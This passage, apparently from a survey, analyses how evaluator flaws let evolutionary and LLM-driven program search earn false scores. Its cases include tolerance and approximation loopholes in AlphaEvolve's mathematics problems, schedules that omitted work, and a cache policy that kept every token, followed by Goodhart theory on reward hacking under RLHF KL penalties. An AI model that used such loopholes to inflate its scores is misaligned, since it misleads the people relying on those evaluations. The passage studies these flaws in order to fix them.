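The analytic quotient produced larger formulas, perhaps partly because it loses the divisor's sign. Ni also ran versions of the search that minimised both formula size and error. These did not produce the extreme test errors even with protected division, presumably because shorter formulas have fewer places where a singularity can occur, but the analytic quotient still did better.

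Other researchers have since adopted the analytic quotient. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) uses it instead of protected division on the grounds that a continuous formula makes better predictions, even though the search itself does not need continuity.

### Singularities that the score rewards

A formula that gives huge values on new data is a bad prediction, not an exploit. If the singularity did not improve the training score, it was an accident in a region the evaluator never tested. In the example with eleven measurements, the singularity did raise the score, but it did so by fitting a bad reading, which a polynomial with enough terms could also do without division. In both cases the evaluator's arithmetic was correct, but it had too little data.

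Protected division allows something closer to a true exploit. Take the formula

y = x + 0.1 × (0 ÷ (x − 0.5))

With protected division, 0 ÷ (x − 0.5) is 0 everywhere except at x = 0.5, where the rule returns 1. The formula therefore gives 0.6 at the bad reading and x at the other ten points, so its error is exactly zero. This perfect score is false because it depends on the value a programmer picked to stop the program from failing. With ordinary division, the formula would give NaN at x = 0.5. The interval check would reject the formula, and the analytic quotient would make the extra term zero everywhere. A search would seldom hit a constant such as 0.5 by chance, but a denominator of exactly zero is much easier to reach with whole-number data or two inputs that are sometimes equal.

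Dick writes that genetic programming tends to exploit the quirks of protected operators to fit the training data. His experiments and those of Ni and of Pennachin and colleagues are consistent with that, but they measured how often the test error was bad, not how much the divisions had improved the training score. Measuring that would require replacing each suspicious division in the final formulas with a constant and scoring the formulas again on the training data. A much worse score would mean that the search had been using the singularity, while a nearly unchanged score would mean that the singularity was an accident.

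## Run records: evolutionary search with language models in 2025 and 2026

In the symbolic regression experiments, as in the older cases, new candidates came from random changes to existing ones. AlphaEvolve and similar systems instead prompt a language model with some of the better programs found so far, and the model writes altered versions. These changes can be larger and more sensible than random mutations, but the search still selects programs only by their scores, so a flaw in the evaluator can mislead it just as before.

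These systems can leave better evidence than the older ones, because the candidates are readable programs and researchers can publish them with the objects they produced. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) published both for many of their AlphaEvolve experiments. The faulty evaluators are harder to study, because authors tend to print the corrected scoring rule and describe the fault in only a sentence or two.

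### How AlphaEvolve searches

Georgiev's team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most of them, the goal is to find an object, such as a set of points or a function, that maximizes or minimizes some quantity, so the evaluator can calculate the score from the object. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and can work with thousands of samples. A single evaluation can run for hours, and users can add advice about the problem to the prompt.

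For most problems, the team used "search mode", in which the evolved program searches for the object instead of describing it. The program has a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects. Each new program also starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it.

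Search mode probably makes exploits easier to find and more likely to persist. A program that tests millions of objects can run into a flaw in the evaluator by ordinary numerical search, even if the language model didn't write an exploit. If the best object so far has a false score, every later program starts from it, including programs that would never have found it.

In the other main mode, the evolved program must work for problems of any size, and its score is an average over several sizes, so the choice of sizes matters a great deal. One problem asked for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n by n grid while leaving one cell uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 36. The search found the best possible tiling for every perfect square and gave inconsistent results on other sizes.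 The evaluator worked correctly, but its score measured a narrower goal than the one in the prompt.

### Impossible scores in the mathematics study

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the problem set-up instead of genuine solutions. It appeared in the first problem they tried, which concerns how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. For each shift between 0 and 1, the overlap is the area under the product of the function and its shifted copy. The score is the smallest overlap divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

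The evaluator estimated the areas numerically and accepted any function. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the search always found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got "impossibly high scores". They don't print these functions.

A function that equals 1 between 0 and 2 and zero elsewhere has an area of 2. Its smallest overlap with a shifted copy of itself is 1, at a shift of 1, so its true score is 1/2², or 1/4. Suppose the evaluator estimates areas from the function's values at 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on, and tries shifts halfway between these steps, such as 0.0005 and 0.0015. Lowering the function to 0.01 at exactly the sampled points doesn't change the true areas, because single points have no width. But the evaluator now computes an area of 0.02 for the function. For the overlap, it multiplies a sampled value of 0.01 by an unsampled value of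 1, which gives a smallest area of about 0.01. The score is 0.01/0.02², or 25, about 60 times the proven limit.

Lowering the sampled points to d gives a score of 1/(4d), so lowering them to 0.001 raises the score to 250. At d = 0 the score becomes 0/0, or NaN. An approximation error can therefore produce an unbounded score, as a formula with a singularity can, and the calculation may never overflow.

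Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. A step function is constant across each step, so one sample per step gives its exact area. With this restriction, the search improved the earlier bounds on several closely related problems.

The team also mentions evaluators that checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold at every point. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and so on. The function (x − 0.501)(x − 0.509) is positive at all of those points but negative between 0.501 and 0.509. The same weakness let evolved formulas hide a singularity between two measurements. For one problem of this type, the team compared a fast evaluator using floating-point arithmetic, which they call leaky, with a slower, more reliable one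 using exact fractions.

In another case, the networks were valid but the scoring rule was flawed. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given density of connections, which Razborov had already solved. The evaluator took 100 networks, plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and used the area under the lines as the score, with smaller areas better. The score soon fell below the area under the true curve, which would be impossible with a correct scoring rule.

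The error came from using straight lines to join points on a curve. A network with half of all possible connections need not contain any triangles, while one with two thirds must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between these points, at 58.3% of possible connections, a straight line gives a minimum of 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9% because the curve bulges upwards. The search placed its networks so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

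The team replaced the lines with limits that always hold. Removing connections can't add triangles, and adding connections raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in connections. Halfway between the two networks, these limits guarantee only that some network has a triangle density of 22.2% or less, so the new score uses 22.2%. Gaps now make the score worse, and the search converged on the correct curve.

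A surprising score can also reveal a mistake in the theory, which a rule that discards every unexpected result would hide. In one problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, the team tried to confirm a constant they believed was 0.28 for polynomials of degree five. The search could not find a polynomial that required more than 0.21. The polynomial (z − 1)⁴(z + 4) requires exactly 0.21, because the sum of the fourth powers of its critical points is 84, the square of the sum of its squared roots is 400, and 84/400 is 0.21. The team had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots add up to zero, and Tang later proved the new constant correct.

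### Distances that are only nearly equal

Some problems require exact equality, which floating-point arithmetic can seldom confirm. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Calculated distances rarely agree in every digit because of rounding, so an evaluator normally has to accept nearly equal distances.

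If the evaluator treats distances that differ by up to 0.001 as equal, for example, a false counterexample is easy to build. Clipping a small piece off each corner of a triangle with three sides of length 1 leaves a convex polygon with six vertices in three close pairs. From any vertex, the four vertices at the other two corners are all almost 1 away. If the clipped pieces have sides of 0.0005, those four distances differ by at most 0.0005, so the polygon passes.

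Georgiev and colleagues describe their final scoring rule but give no thresholds from earlier versions. The rule scales the polygon so that its largest distance is 1. For each vertex, it finds the four distances that are closest to one another and calculates the largest ratio between any of them and their average. It then divides this ratio by the square of the polygon's shortest side. They say this prevented naive attempts to cheat by moving points very close together or very far apart.

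The clipped triangle shows why they needed the square. Exactly equal distances give a ratio of 1, so the table uses how far the ratio exceeds 1, and lower values are better.

| Side of clipped piece | Difference between the four distances | Excess divided by shortest side | Excess divided by its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 500 |
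| 0.0001 | 0.00010 | 0.50 | 5,000 |

The excess shrinks in proportion to the clipped corners, so dividing it by the shortest side would only keep the score from improving as the corners shrink. Dividing by the square of that side makes the score worse as they shrink. With this rule, the search found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four.

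The team took similar precautions elsewhere. In a problem about points that form no convex polygon of a certain size, the evaluator returned minus infinity if two points were too close together or three were almost in a line. Minus infinity does no harm here because it is the worst possible score.

In a search for infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other, nearly parallel cylinders could make the score unreliable. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, so rounding errors grow. The team therefore required the cylinders, each with a radius of 1, to touch within a cube 100 units wide. For seven cylinders, the search reached a total squared error of around 10⁻²³, which means the distances were wrong by roughly a trillionth. For eight, it could not get below 0.003. If that error is spread evenly over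 the 28 pairs, each distance is wrong by about 0.01. An evaluator that allowed errors of 0.02 might have accepted this as a solution for eight cylinders, which is an open problem.

A tolerance is harmless if somebody proves that an exact solution exists near the approximate one. The team did this for spheres in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve raised the number known to fit around a central sphere from 592 to 593. There, an error below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for a proof. For a problem about distributing points evenly on a sphere, the team accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof to future work, so those results are still candidates.

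Sometimes the language model can read the tolerance in the scoring code. One test problem was to stack blocks so that the top one sticks out as far as possible over the edge of a table. The code required the whole stack to balance with a small safety margin, but it let each block within the stack break its own balance condition by the same small amount. A stack of four or more blocks could therefore score slightly above the true maximum, and the evaluator would have accepted it. The evolved program used the tolerance only to stay on the safe side, placing its stack two tolerances short of the maximum.

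### Small overlaps in packed circles

Circle packing has become a common test for these systems. One version asks for N circles in a unit square, with the sum of their radii as large as possible. The circles may touch but not overlap. If the checker allows overlaps of up to t, and the same tolerance applies at the edges of the square, the program can enlarge every radius by t/2 and still pass. This adds N·t/2 to the score.

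| Tolerated overlap | Gain with 26 circles | Gain with 100 circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000013 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0000013 | 0.000005 |

These gains are small, but so are many differences between records. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's first published packings improved the records in the third decimal place, and that they had deliberately cut off further digits. Other researchers then improved on those packings in later decimals, and a short new run of AlphaEvolve beat their results. When results are this close, the treatment of overlaps can decide which one holds the record.

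*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a Python program of about 400 lines that repeatedly asked the language model Claude Fable 5.1 for a complete new packing program. A separate checker tested each packing for overlaps with zero tolerance and recalculated the sum of the radii. It also shrank packings slightly, because rounding could otherwise leave two touching circles overlapping by around 10⁻¹⁶ and make the checker reject a good packing. Shrinking a hundred radii by 10⁻¹² each reduces their sum by only 10⁻¹⁰.

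Sander reports ten new records for packings of 101 to 114 circles, at a cost of $27.72. Packomania, the website that keeps the records, accepted all ten. For 26 and 32 circles, his results matched the existing records or fell short by at most 0.000001. A tolerance of 0.0000001 would have added 0.0000013 to the result for 26 circles and 0.0000016 to the result for 32, enough to turn a shortfall of 0.000001 into a false record.

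The ten records improved on the old ones by 2.4% to 5.4%. The old records were visibly weak, so these gains are less suspicious than they might look next to the small margins elsewhere. The old record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles. That can't be the best possible, since adding a tiny circle in a gap always increases the sum. The new values rise steadily with the number of circles, as they should.

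The records are weaker evidence about evolution. According to Sander's own log, his simple starting program had already beaten all ten before the language model changed anything. The 14 later rounds raised the total over all his targets by about 1%.

### Schedules that left out the work

The false scores that Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* arose because their evaluator never checked that a program had done the whole task, not because of tolerances. They compared three systems, EvoX, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve), using the same language model for each. Each system had 40 independent runs of 200 rounds per task.

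In one task, the programs had to schedule database transactions so that they would all finish as early as possible. There were three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score was 1,000,000/(1 + the finishing time). The evaluator checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it included all 100.

| System | Best score | Finishing time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
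| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Under the check that Oved and colleagues describe, an empty schedule might have scored higher, because it also contains no duplicates and a finishing time of zero gives a score of 1,000,000. The GenProg test that accepted an empty list as sorted had the same kind of gap.

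Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the single-transaction trick. At that rate, a researcher would have a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and about a 14% chance in three. AdaEvolve had the highest average best score per run of the three systems, at 4,766. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, below the averages for EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229). So AdaEvolve probably ranked first on this task only because of two runs that skipped almost all the work.

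Oved and colleagues kept these programs in their main results to make their numbers comparable with earlier work, and explained the flaw in an appendix. They argue, correctly, that more runs are useful partly because they expose such flaws. But this also makes the task poor evidence for their main claim, that the ranking of systems changes with the number of runs. Their other tasks support that claim better.

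OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two, which made it look 13% better than EvoX's best. This case may be more worrying because a researcher would hope for a gain of that size and, from the score alone, would have no reason to check further.

### A cache policy that threw nothing away

A similar missing check affected a search for better memory use in language models. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about each token (a word or part of a word) in its KV cache. Discarding part of the cache saves memory but can make the answers worse, so the hard part is choosing which tokens to keep. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to write policies that make this choice. Each candidate policy scored the tokens and returned a list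 of those to keep. The evaluator then measured how well the model answered questions about long texts with only those tokens in its cache.

In one run, a mutation deleted `[-k:]`, the slice that cut the sorted list down to the k best tokens, so the policy returned every token. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a target of discarding 88%, for example, it would have kept all 4,096 instead of about 491. The model therefore answered with an uncompressed cache, and the candidate got an artificially high score.

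This exploit's score was capped, because a policy that keeps everything can do no better than the model without compression. The score therefore looked like the result of an excellent policy rather than an error. By contrast, AdaEvolve's scheduler scored far above anything a full schedule had achieved.

Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the evaluator. A policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats and no positions outside the prompt. The evaluator classes any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. The rules are looser for policies that keep tokens in blocks of 20, because the number kept depends on how the blocks fit. These policies must return a non-empty list with no repeats and no positions outside the prompt, and the list must be the same length for every prompt in a batch. If all the prompts were equally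 long, a list of every token would meet these conditions, so the protection must come from the code that selects the blocks. The same exploit might still be possible if a mutation could change that code.

Another failure in the project involved no exploit. The early searches scored policies with only 12% of the cache discarded, and the fourth version reached 85.5 points. That version fell about 20 points behind existing methods when the team discarded 25%, and about 40 points behind at 83%. Its score had been accurate for light compression, but the team wanted a policy for heavy compression. They moved the search to 83%, and the resulting policy did much better at that level.

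Scores based on error rates can't become infinite, but they can favour useless solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The score combined the rates of false alarms and missed attacks, with different weights. If false alarms count ten times as much as misses, a probe that never raises an alarm has a total error of 1, while one that catches half the attacks and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless requests has an error of 1.5.

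Kramár and colleagues later evaluated the probes with somewhat different weights and on test data that differed from the training data, and a probe from AlphaEvolve still beat the other baselines. This makes it less likely that the gain came from a quirk of the original score.

### Causes of the false scores

| Case | Cause | Size of the false gain |
|---|---|---|
| Function and its shifted copy | numerical approximation | "impossibly high" |
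| Triangles in networks | straight lines in place of a curve | better than the true optimum |
| Polygon with nearly equal distances | numerical tolerance | not stated |
| Schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | missing check | 4.9 times the best full schedule |
| Schedule with about 255 of 300 transactions | missing check | 13% |
| Cache policy that kept every token | missing check | at most the score without compression |
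| None | overflow or crash | none |

No false score in these accounts came from numerical overflow, a NaN or a crashed evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues list leaky approximations and unreliable answers from cheap language models among their loopholes, but no overflows or crashes. In the study of expert users, the AlphaEvolve candidates that returned an unexpected type of value also got through because a check was missing.

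The closest case to a numerical breakdown came from a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around the corners of a corridor. The team found that standard software for cutting one shape with another accumulated errors and often "blew up" after thousands of cuts. They instead represented the object as a cloud of points and counted only the small cells that stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. Errors in this count can only make the object look smaller, so the search could not use them to raise its score.

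Several things may explain the lack of overflows and crashes. Many of these evaluators are written in Python, where integers don't overflow and ordinary division by zero raises an error. The mathematics evaluators often gave invalid objects an infinitely bad score, so a failure was unlikely to count as a success. Authors may also have fixed crashes before publishing, as Feldt may have done. These accounts come from a handful of teams, so they don't establish how common such faults are.

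A tolerance exploit can gain only about as much as the tolerance allows, so it may look like a modest improvement, unlike an infinite score. Genuine improvements in the mathematics study are often just as small, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to whether it is real. For example, AlphaEvolve lowered the bound in one problem from 1.50992 to 1.5032, about 0.4%, and in another from 0.380927 to 0.380924, less than 0.001%.

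Georgiev and colleagues caught the false scores for overlapping functions and for triangles because mathematicians had already proved limits on those scores. For an open problem, there may be no proven limit close enough to the best known result to expose a small false gain. Someone then has to check the object itself with exact arithmetic or a proof.

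## Theory: what happens to the goal when a score has no upper limit

The language-model studies recorded false gains as small as 13% and others that were "impossibly high". Researchers who study Goodhart's law mathematically ask more generally how much of the goal is still achieved as a search pushes its proxy higher. Their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the errors in the score, and several of the documented cases violate those assumptions.

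### Regressional and extremal divergence

Manheim and Garrabrant built their categories on a discussion that Garrabrant published in December 2017. In the regressional form, as they describe it, a high score can come from a lucky error as well as from real merit, so a search that picks high scorers favours both. They model the score as the goal plus normally distributed noise. A candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lucky error, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. They consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, because in this model candidates with higher scores are still better on average.

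Extremal divergence is more serious, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of it. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the designer relies on a simplified relation between proxy and goal that holds only in the ordinary range. In their example, someone fits a curve with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed data, but selection then moves to regions where those terms are large. The Euler method in Karl Sims's swimming simulator fits this description closely, because its errors hardly matter until selection favours creatures that twitch fast.

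In the second version, a change in regime, the relation between score and goal switches at a boundary. The model sets the goal equal to the score plus a constant x when the score is at most a, and to the score plus a different constant y above that. The largest number a format can hold is a boundary of this kind, but the model's boundary is a value of the score, so a search crosses it by raising the score. In the aircraft-braking case, the boundary was a value of the force, and the score became perfect only after a program had crossed it, so watching for unusually high scores would have given no warning beforehand.

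The blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* calls both forms over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid, though it accepts that the regressional form is inevitable in unconstrained optimisation. That seems right for the regressional form, since a designer who knows that the winner's score is too high can discount it, but a designer can't do this for a flaw nobody knows about.

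### The best of a million candidates

A small model helps show the difference between the two forms. Each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of a million normal values lies on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.9. Value and error contribute equally, so about 3.4 of this is true value. The best true value among the million is about 4.9, so the search obtains roughly 70% of what it could have had with an error-free score, but searching further always helps.

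Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 hits a flaw that returns infinity. A sample of n candidates contains at least one of these with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, and when it does, one of them wins. The last column of the table assumes that these candidates are otherwise ordinary, with an average true value of 0.

| Candidates | Best score without the flaw | Its true value | Chance that a flawed candidate wins | Average true value of the winner, with the flaw |
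|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 63% | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 99.995% | 0.0002 |

Without the flaw, searching ten times as many candidates raises the true value by only 0.3 to 0.4. With the flaw, the average true value peaks at about 2.5 for a search of around 7,000 candidates and then collapses. Because further search adds so little, the best point to stop comes long before the flaw is likely to appear.

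The true value of a flawed winner depends on the flaw, and 0 is a generous assumption for a program that brakes with enormous force. If flawed candidates had a true value of −100, the winner's true value in a search of 10,000 candidates would average about −7, even though the search would find a good candidate nine times out of ten.

A flaw that returned a false score of 10 would do almost exactly as much damage as one that returned infinity, because the best legitimate score in a sample of a million exceeds 10 in fewer than one in a million searches.

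### Inheritance and gradual improvement

In evolution, the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next, so candidates aren't drawn independently. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an important case but mention it only in a footnote. They mostly model selection as a cut-off that admits everything scoring above it.

A rare flaw can be much easier to find when each step toward it raises the score. Suppose the flaw requires five separate changes to a program, and each has a one in ten chance of appearing in a new candidate. If all five must appear together, the search needs about 100,000 candidates. If each change raises the score slightly and the search keeps it, the search needs about ten candidates per change, or 50 in total. Sims's creatures probably improved in steps like these, because twitching a little faster would have given them a little more free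 energy.

If the partial changes bring no gain, evolution loses this advantage and may do worse than random sampling, because its population gathers around the high scorers and the flaw may lie elsewhere.

Choosing the best of n independent candidates can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most n, so a flaw with a probability of one in 100,000 is selected in at most 1% of searches with 1,000 candidates. This limit does not apply to evolution, because selection changes the distribution that candidates come from, starting with the second generation. Once a flawed candidate appears, its descendants inherit the flaw, and selection can refine it. The percentages in the table are therefore a guide only to how a flaw first appears in a random starting population.

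### Errors with heavy tails

Some errors fall between ordinary noise and a flaw that returns infinity. They are usually modest and occasionally enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. The normal and exponential distributions do not have heavy tails. For the exponential distribution with rate 1, the probability is exactly e^(−t).

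Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is an example of a heavy-tailed distribution. It looks like a wide bell curve, but about one value in 1,000 is above 10, which essentially never happens with a standard normal. The table shows the winner's average true value for different kinds of error, with the true values still standard normal.

| Candidates | Normal error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
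|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best score rises from about 14 to about 140 while the winner's true value falls almost to the average of an unselected candidate. By far the most likely cause of a score of 140 is a single huge error. A candidate with such an error needs no particular true value to win, so we learn almost nothing about that value from its high score. With normal errors, a high score most likely comes from a candidate that is both fairly good and fairly lucky. Exponential errors are the borderline case, where more search neither helps nor harms.

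Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of the results in the two outer columns. They considered a search that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold, and then raised the threshold without limit. Both results assume that the error and the true value are independent. If the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail and the true value has a clearly lighter one, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to that of an unselected candidate. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the accepted candidates' average true value rises without limit.

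### A penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour

The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns a common safeguard in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, they subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy, the language model's behaviour before this training. They hope the reward model remains accurate for behaviour close to the base policy.

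The penalty is a weight β times the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the new policy P and the base policy Q:

KL = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence of the new policy from the original takes the logarithm of how many times as likely each output has become, and averages this over the new policy's outputs. Making a rare output a thousand times as common therefore adds little to the divergence if the output remains rare.

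Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards under the base policy have a heavy tail and a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The proof assumes that adding a word to a text has a predictable result and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which are true of language models. It does not assume that value and error are independent.

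The proof constructs the policy by changing the base policy's small probability q of a reward above some threshold t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t, where c is a constant, and scales down the probability of everything else to compensate. Rewards above t then contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) is eventually smaller than a·t for any positive a, so the divergence is smaller than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence approaches zero as t grows, while the contribution to the average remains at least c.

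The table shows this calculation for c = 1, which raises the average reward by about 1.5 with the heavy-tailed distribution and by about 1 with the other two.

| Threshold | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential | KL cost, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 5,000 |

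With normally distributed rewards, extreme outputs are so rare under the base policy that making them even slightly common requires a large departure from it. With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can get the same gain in average reward with a smaller departure by favoring more extreme outputs.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value has a light tail, a policy with a KL divergence near zero from the base policy must have almost the same average true value. Together, the two results show that a policy can get an enormous reward and be no more useful than the model was before training. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

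A flaw that returns infinity doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions, because the base policy's average reward is then already infinite. The same is true of any other policy that ever hits the flaw. Subtracting a finite penalty leaves the average infinite, so the objective no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

A large finite score shows how weak the penalty is. If the base policy hits the flaw once in 100,000 outputs, a policy that hits it every time has a KL divergence of ln(100,000), or 11.5. In the normal model with β = 1, the best policy that ignores the flaw achieves a reward minus penalty of 1, so the policy that always exploits the flaw does better once the false score exceeds 12.5. A score near the double-precision limit of about 10³⁰⁸ would outweigh the penalty at any weight a developer might reasonably choose. Scores on a real computer have a largest value,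 so their distribution can't have a true heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values are large enough and it follows a heavy-tailed pattern within its range.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty raises the average true value of the outputs. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Because the reward is the sum of the true value and the error, this factor splits into one part for each, and the part for the true value favours better outputs whatever the errors are. In the normal model, the average true value is 1/β, so it is 2 when β is 0.5 and 10 when β is 0.1, and it grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

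### Reasons for caution about the theorem

Kwa and colleagues proved that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training finds them. They say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that reward and KL divergence may well both grow, in which case the true value could grow too. A policy that produces one extraordinary output in 10,000 texts is also hard to learn by trial and error, because training has to come across that output first. They expect trouble mainly in certain set-ups, such as when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. They argue informally that once the reward from exploits is large in such a set-up, a policy can raise its reward more by making its exploits more severe than by improving its ordinary answers, and it can let quality fall to do this.

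To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, they also used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a language model. Most of the results looked roughly normal, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. This is good evidence against a smooth heavy tail but weak evidence against rare flaws, because a sample of 30,000 has about a 74% chance of missing a flaw that affects one in 100,000 sequences.

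For that reason, Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for sequences with high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would give a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for so much divergence. But they acknowledge that the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

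Kwa and colleagues most doubt the assumption that errors in the reward are independent of the true value. In earlier experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance eventually falls as training pushes the reward up. If the errors were light-tailed and independent, performance shouldn't fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are related, although they didn't test this.

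### When the error depends on the true value

A small change to the normal model shows how much it matters that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suppose that the error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but only mediocre candidates can have large errors, so they take all the top places. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the winner's true value as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because candidates at the upper end of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Either way, the winner's true value stops rising, whereas with independent errors it would rise without limit.

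Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied dependence more systematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They build on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which distinguishes a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They add a benign form, in which the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero but the goal keeps rising. The normal model is benign. Among candidates scoring above 6.9, the correlation is only about 0.2, but raising the threshold would still find better candidates.

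For normal values and errors that may be correlated, they show that above a high threshold m the average true value is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the half found earlier. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both parts have light tails.

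That conclusion relies on their result's condition that the true value varies more than the error. Suppose instead that a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so that worse candidates tend to have larger positive errors. The scores still have a variance of 2, and the best of a million still scores about 6.9. But the fraction is now −0.25, so the winner's average true value is about −1.7. The scores have exactly the same distribution as in the model where the winner's true value is 3.4, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two models apart.

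In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the error has a heavy tail and depends on the goal. The goal is never below zero, and the smaller it is, the larger the error tends to be. As the score rises, the average goal falls toward zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. When the score is above 10, the average goal is about 1/100 in one version and about 1/1,000 in a version with a lighter tail. This is a single constructed example, and they leave open what happens when the goal itself has a heavy tail, but it shows that you can't predict how much damage a search will do from the weight of the error's tail alone.

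Overflow tends to create this kind of dependence, because the behavior that makes a candidate bad at the task also produces the largest scoring errors. A braking program requests a force so large that it overflows to zero, and a five-in-a-row player crashes its opponent by placing its mark where it is useless.

### A stricter penalty

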